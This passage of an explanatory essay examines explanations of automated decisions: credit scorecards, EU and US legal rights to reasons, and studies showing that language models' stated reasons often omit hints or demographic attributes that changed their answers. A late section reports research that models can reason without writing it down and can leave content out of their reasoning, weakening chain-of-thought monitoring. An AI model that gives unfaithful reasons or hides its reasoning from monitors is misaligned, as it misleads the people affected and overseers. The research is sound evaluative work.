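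The full table of points does everything the other accounts do if the bank also reveals the cutoffs and the total needed for approval. Because the table is the model, the applicant can use it to find the error, work out each way to qualify and question whether a short time in a job should matter so much. Lumadjeng and colleagues found that when they simplified a formula, the simplified version could lose agreement with the original faster than it lost predictive accuracy. A bank might therefore have a scorecard that predicts default well but whose reasons often differ from those of its black box. Quoting that scorecard in letters about the black box's decisions would mislead applicants, so the bank would do better to use the scorecard to make the decisions too.

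### What European law requires

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the use of personal data generally, not just in credit. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where such decisions are allowed, the person can usually demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only the preamble, which isn't binding, explicitly mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision reached", and scholars long disagreed about whether the regulation contained such a right.

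Vaassen warned in 2022 that organisations could escape even these limited duties by giving a person a minor role in the decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the duty to explain would fall on the lender, while only the bureau would have the information needed to do so.

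In February 2025 the Court ruled on what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to explain how far changes in the personal data would have changed the result.

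The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a plausible explanation based on some other model. But the Court set no test of an explanation's fidelity, and its suggestion nearly endorses counterfactuals. In the example above, a European bank could perhaps satisfy the ruling by telling the applicant only about the card balance. The applicant would learn of the stranger's missed payment only by also using the separate right to a copy of their own data.

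The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the developer to make the system transparent enough for a bank to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 86 lets the person affected ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so after the 2025 ruling it may matter most for decisions in which people play a real part.

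| Rule | Who receives the explanation | What it must cover | Whether it must be true of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The refused applicant | Specific principal reasons | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person, on request | Procedure and principles applied to their data | Yes, but with no test of fidelity |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The person | Human review and a chance to contest; explanation appears only in the preamble | Not stated |
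| AI Act, Article 13 | The bank | How to interpret and use the output | No test of fidelity |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No test of fidelity |

Both AI Act articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, including Article 13, to December 2027. According to *The Explainability Trilemma*, an essay on AI assurance, the Council and Parliament had adopted positions on the delay by March 2026 and were negotiating the final text. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, which the proposal would not delay. But it covers only systems classed as high-risk under the part that would be delayed, so a bank could dispute whether Article 86 has any force until that part applies.

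*The Explainability Trilemma* objects that laws like Article 13 ignore a mathematical limit. It reports a 2025 proof by Shrisha Rao that no regulation can guarantee unrestricted models, simple explanations and low explanation error together. The essay also points out that the proof only guarantees that the explanation and the model disagree on some possible inputs, which may never occur. The limit matters even less for a refused applicant than for a bank that claims to summarize briefly how its model treats everybody, because the applicant needs reasons that are true of one decision.

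### What disclosure costs

A bank that explains its refusals also tells people how to get around its rules. The applicant who owes $8,000 could open a second card with a $10,000 limit, which would lower their credit use to 40% and qualify them without repaying any of the debt. If many people did this, credit use would stop predicting default, and the bank might charge other borrowers more to cover its losses.

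Vredenburgh proposes explaining what causes people to repay, as well as which inputs the model uses. An applicant who learned that people with smaller debts are more likely to keep up their payments would have a reason to reduce the debt itself. This is good advice for the applicant, but it does little to protect the bank, because opening a second card would still improve an application. The bank would do better to change the factor, for example by measuring debt against income. It would also need good evidence about what causes repayment, which its own records may not provide.

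Explaining loan decisions can also expose trade secrets. A credit bureau can explain one decision without publishing its formula, and Vaassen points out that the relation between inputs and outputs can be studied from outside. But a competitor who collected enough explanations could reconstruct a short scorecard. Vaassen also worries that people would have to prove in every case that their request didn't threaten a trade secret, which few could afford to do. A confidential audit of the model would protect the secret and could expose bias, but it wouldn't tell applicants how to qualify.

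The Court's 2025 ruling moves some of this burden to the company. A company that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the applicant's interest in access against the company's interest in secrecy in each case. National law can't exclude all trade secrets from access in advance. This is fairer to applicants, but someone refused a €10 phone contract may not want to wait for a decision.

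Explanations can also be true and still hide discrimination. Suppose that 16% of the women who apply to the bank have been in their job for less than two years, compared with 4% of the men, perhaps because more of the women have recently returned from caring for children. If the applicants are otherwise alike, the bank will refuse about 30% of the women and 22% of the men under its scorecard. Every refused woman who asks why will receive a true and specific reason, but she won't be able to see the pattern from her own letter.

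Vredenburgh would have free experts collect such cases so that somebody can notice. Similarly, under American employment law, a statistical disparity obliges the employer to justify its hiring practice. One rule of thumb treats a group's selection rate as suspicious if it is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The bank approves women at about 91% of the rate for men, so it would pass that test even though it refuses women nearly a third more often. In November 2025, the bureau proposed changes to Regulation B that mainly targeted claims about such disparities. Under these changes, lenders would no longer have to answer for unintended disparities.

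## Explanations that language models give in words

A bank could use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to assess loan applications, and then ask it for the reasons the bank owes to refused applicants. The model would write these in seconds, in plain English, but they may not describe what produced its answer. They differ from both of the usual categories of explanation. A scorecard's points are the calculation that produces the decision, while LIME and SHAP are separate methods that people apply to a finished model.

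A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and further training then rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. From this, a model can learn what a convincing reason for refusing a loan looks like. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary training doesn't tie a stated reason to the computation behind the answer.

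The timing of a model's reasons also matters. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model then computes its answer from that text as well as from the question, so the reasoning can affect the result. If the model works out in writing that an applicant's debts are 45% of income, it can use that figure in the next step. A justification written after the answer can't have affected that answer, though it may still be accurate. Reasoning written beforehand can also be inaccurate, because the model may already be likely to refuse the application before it writes anything, and then produce an argument for refusal.

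### Planting a cause

Nobody can tell from the text alone whether the reasons are the real ones, so researchers change the input and watch the answer. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer and reasons.
2. Ask again with one change, such as a hint that another answer is correct or a different religion for a loan applicant.
3. See whether the answer changes.
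4. If it does, check whether the stated reasons mention the change.

One way to test a language model's stated reasons is to add a hint to the question. If the answer follows the hint but the reasons never mention it, they have left out something that changed the answer. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The hint was a sentence stating that a particular wrong option was correct.

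| Model | Accuracy without the hint | Accuracy with the wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 27% | 74% | Almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 17% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 15% | 85% | Almost none |

A hint this blunt is close to an instruction, so it isn't surprising that the models usually followed it. The missing acknowledgements are more worrying, because medical records contain similar hints, such as a referral letter that says "probable migraine". A doctor who gives a model the whole record for a second opinion may get the first doctor's guess back, supported by medical reasons that don't mention the letter, and mistake it for independent confirmation. Claude followed wrong hints about as often as the other models, but a doctor who read its explanations would have known to discount the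 answer in half of the cases.

### Religion and the same debts

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the test for loan decisions, hiring and university admissions. Their program proposes attributes that might matter, writes two versions of each application that differ in one attribute, and has a model decide on both. If the model approves only one version in some pairs, and those approvals favour one value of the attribute more than chance would explain, the attribute affects decisions. Another language model then reads the reasons that the deciding model gave in those pairs. If the deciding model cited the attribute in no more than 30% of the pairs, Arcuschin and colleagues count it as an unstated bias.

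On 2,500 invented loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. Religion appeared in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the matched pairs where the decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, the model described the debts as an insurmountable problem for one applicant and as outweighed by a good credit history for the other.

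Five of the seven models favoured women in the loan task, by between 1.5 and 2.8 points, but usually did not cite sex as a reason. Three favoured applicants whose English seemed better. An auditor who read the reasons one at a time would see ordinary remarks about debts and income, but comparing the paired decisions reveals the pattern.

The method can miss biases because it tests only attributes that the program proposes, and it can misjudge them because a changed sentence may convey more than the intended attribute. An automatic check removed 42% of the proposed attributes for reasons like this. To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues planted 40 secret biases in a model, and the method found 34 of them. They also planted 40 biases that the model stated openly, and the method correctly set all of those aside.

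An explanation can mention an attribute and still be wrong about whether it affected the decision. Reasoning from Grok 4.1 Fast often included demographic details and then dismissed them, in one case as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The method counts such a dismissal as a mention, so it wouldn't flag the attribute even if the attribute had changed the decision. The dismissal would then be false, and it would mislead a reader more than leaving the attribute out.

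Training a model to reason at greater length may not reduce its unstated biases. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which was trained this way, with a related model that wasn't, and found the same number of unstated biases in each model's loan decisions.

### Taking away the stated reasons

Researchers also run the reverse test, removing a reason the model did give. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six models answer 150 medical exam questions and list the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. In one case, about a newborn with several abnormalities, a model's answer changed when they deleted the heart defect but not when they deleted the unusual facial features, which the model had also cited. Across all questions, deleting a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3%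 of the time. Afolabi and colleagues found a lower figure, about 10%, when they blanked out the part of the question behind each step of a model's reasoning.

These percentages may make the explanations look worse than they are. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray would probably keep the diagnosis if someone crossed out the cough, even though the cough was one of the reasons. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time can't detect reasons that work together.

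The test can also be too lenient. Bolla and colleagues found that deletions changed 40% of wrong answers but only 21% of correct ones, and they suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that models' wrong answers are less stable, so almost any edit can change them. Consistent with this, answers that varied more when the researchers repeated the identical question also changed more often after a deletion. Researchers could separate the two explanations by also deleting irrelevant details and measuring how often the answer changes. The hint test has less of this problem because a model is unlikely to switch to the exact option in the hint by chance.

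### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation is easier to check than a list of reasons because it predicts what the model will do, but some models avoid making that prediction. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) describes a hypothetical clinic where a worker asks a language model what would happen to a patient with chest pain if only one blood test changed from abnormal to normal. The model replies that it depends on the overall picture, which leaves the worker little to test.

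In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to specify exactly what would change their predictions. In one task, each model predicted heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol for all 1,936 combinations of values, which showed the researchers everywhere its prediction changed. They then asked the model to alter each patient's details so that it would have made the opposite prediction, and gave it the altered patient in a new conversation.

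The alterations nearly always reversed the prediction, but they were much larger than necessary. With OpenAI's o3, about a third of the altered heart patient records had the most extreme values available. Someone who learns that a 60-year-old man would be at low risk if all his readings were as low as possible has learned almost nothing about the model.

When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would reverse a prediction, the models usually changed too little. In a task about predicting income, the share of changes that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. Across all the tasks, the models found the smallest sufficient change only 15% of the time. Unstable decisions can't explain most of these failures. When the researchers reworded one model's income task in 50 ways, 91% of its failed changes failed under every wording.

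A borrower who relied on such advice might pay off $1,000 and still not qualify, or pay off $20,000 when $4,000 would have been enough. The bank should therefore treat the model's explanation as a suggestion to test, like any other counterfactual. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also measures whether the changes affect the evidence people consider relevant. That would show whether an explanation looks sensible, but not whether it is true of the model.

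### Writing letters for another model

Lenders can avoid relying on a language model's explanation of its own decisions by using the language model only to put explanations of another model's decisions into words. A conventional model makes the decision, SHAP calculates how much each input contributed, and the language model turns those numbers into a letter. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) concludes that this is the best role for language models in lending, and that they shouldn't replace explanation methods such as SHAP.

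The arrangement makes errors easier to find, because a program can compare the letter with the numbers. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reproduces a letter that Claude wrote about an applicant in the German Credit data. The letter says the applicant's 70% risk was far above the 25% limit, the length of the loan counted most against them, and their credit history helped. The paper scores the letter as fully faithful because it gives the right values, directions and order.

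The letter also advises the applicant to ask for a loan of about 18 months. SHAP values don't show what decision a different application would receive, so the score doesn't cover the sentence the applicant is most likely to act on. And if the SHAP values misrepresent the model, a letter that matches them perfectly will repeat the mistake.

American rules don't allow a lender that uses credit scoring to leave out a principal reason for a refusal, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes. If a bank let a language model decide and copied the model's stated reasons into the refusal letter, it couldn't be sure it had complied.

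### Reasoning that stays unwritten

Despite these faults, written reasoning can help catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective for this than watching only its actions and final answers. A bank could have staff or software search the reasoning for improper grounds for a decision, such as an applicant's surname.

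Monitoring models by their written reasoning is becoming a weaker safeguard. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models that are better at predicting text can also do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models become more capable, although it measured this only indirectly.

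In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reached a similar conclusion. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. The full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives figures for mathematics problems that models solved without written working. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong student up to about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that would take about 40. Newer models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to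 keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The study doesn't report how often models do this without being told to.

Deciding on a loan from a page of facts probably takes less reasoning than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a model may not need to write down any of the real basis for its decision. Written reasoning that gives an applicant's surname as a ground for refusal shows the bank a problem, but the bank learns much less from reasoning that mentions only debts and income, so it also needs paired tests and comparisons of outcomes.

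### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of its words. One method is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split that activity into separate features. Ideally, each feature responds to something recognisable, such as insults.

Guo and colleagues tested whether such features could reveal a fault in a model's training. They trained two networks on online comments, one with toxic comments included and one without. The task was to judge from a comment, and the features that mattered most when a network processed it, whether that network had been trained on toxic comments. Under their decision-theoretic framework, an ideal reasoner who saw only three features would get about 96% of the possible improvement over guessing.

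The actual gains were small. Guo and colleagues used a language model to stand in for human judges, and seeing three features raised its accuracy by 2 percentage points. Five features raised it by 4, although the last two added almost no information. The judge made little use of the evidence available to it. People might do better, perhaps with training. The ideal reasoner also knew from examples how the features of the two networks differed. A hospital that buys one model would lack this advantage, because it has no clean copy to compare the model with and may not know which fault to look for.

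### Language models built to be readable

Madsen and colleagues, at Guide Labs, argue that developers should build the explanation into the model from the start. Their language model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of concepts just before its output. They sorted labels from millions of documents into more than 33,000 concepts and trained the model to recognise them. The score for each possible next word is the exact sum of contributions from these concepts and from a part of the layer that has no labels. In an invented example, a score of 2.5 for "delirium" might consist of 1.2 from a concept for sudden confusion, 0.8 from one for old age, and 0.5 from the unlabelled part. A developer can turn a concept down and see how the output changes.

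The model scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size on standard benchmarks. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, which may explain some of the gap, rather than the concept layer. In smaller experiments, the layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow as Madsen and colleagues increased computing power about a thousandfold. This gives some reason to hope that readable models won't fall further behind as models improve, although the experiments didn't reach the scale of the largest models.

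Steerling-8B is still much less readable than a scorecard. The unlabelled part of the layer can carry information that no concept covers, and a conventional large network determines which concepts are present. A doctor could see that "sudden confusion" contributed to a diagnosis, but would need other methods to find out why the network applied that concept to the patient.

### Evidence that a doctor can check

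A language model's explanation can help a doctor even if it misdescribes how the model reached its recommendation. Suppose a model recommends a lower dose of a drug and cites a patient's latest kidney test and a prescribing guideline. The doctor can read both and check whether they support the lower dose. If they do, the doctor has a justification that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. The doctor can also catch an error this way, such as a test result that belongs to another patient, without knowing how the model works.

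Some researchers go further and say that explanations help with decisions only if people can use them to verify the model's advice. Guo and colleagues disagree. A statement that the model is often wrong about patients over 80 doesn't verify any particular answer, but it could lead a doctor to rely more on their own examination.

*RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a conventional model, a random forest, predicts whether a patient has diabetes. A language model then retrieves passages from a medical reference work, makes its own prediction and writes an explanation. The doctor sees the explanation only if the two predictions match.

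In a preliminary test, the forest was right for 75% of patients and the language model for 71%, and they agreed on 82%. Since there were only two possible answers, both must have been wrong for about 18% of patients. Doctors would see an explanation only when the two agreed, so about 22% of the explanations they saw would support a wrong prediction and cite medical sources for it. A missing explanation would be a useful warning, because the forest was right in only about 61% of the cases where the two disagreed.

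Agreement also doesn't show that the forest relied on the reasons in the explanation. Bolla and colleagues found that pairs of language models gave the same answer to 81% of questions on average but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited.

Checking takes time, and a fluent explanation can make it seem unnecessary. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns that a well-written but baseless account of a credit decision can be more persuasive than the correct one. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten lay people rate answers to 30 real medical questions from an online forum. The physicians saw clear differences in quality between the models, while the lay people rated all of them favourably. Patients are therefore less able to notice a bad answer, and they may lack access to the records or the training to judge a guideline. A true citation can still mislead doctors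 if the model has left out a second test that supports a different conclusion. Hospitals could reduce this risk by having the system also list the evidence against its recommendation, but doctors would still need to look for evidence it missed.

Checkable evidence is also a poor substitute for a faithful explanation when someone is owed the real reason for a decision. In Arcuschin and colleagues' pair of loan applications, the applicant could have confirmed the debts cited in the refusal without learning that a sentence about religion had changed the decision.
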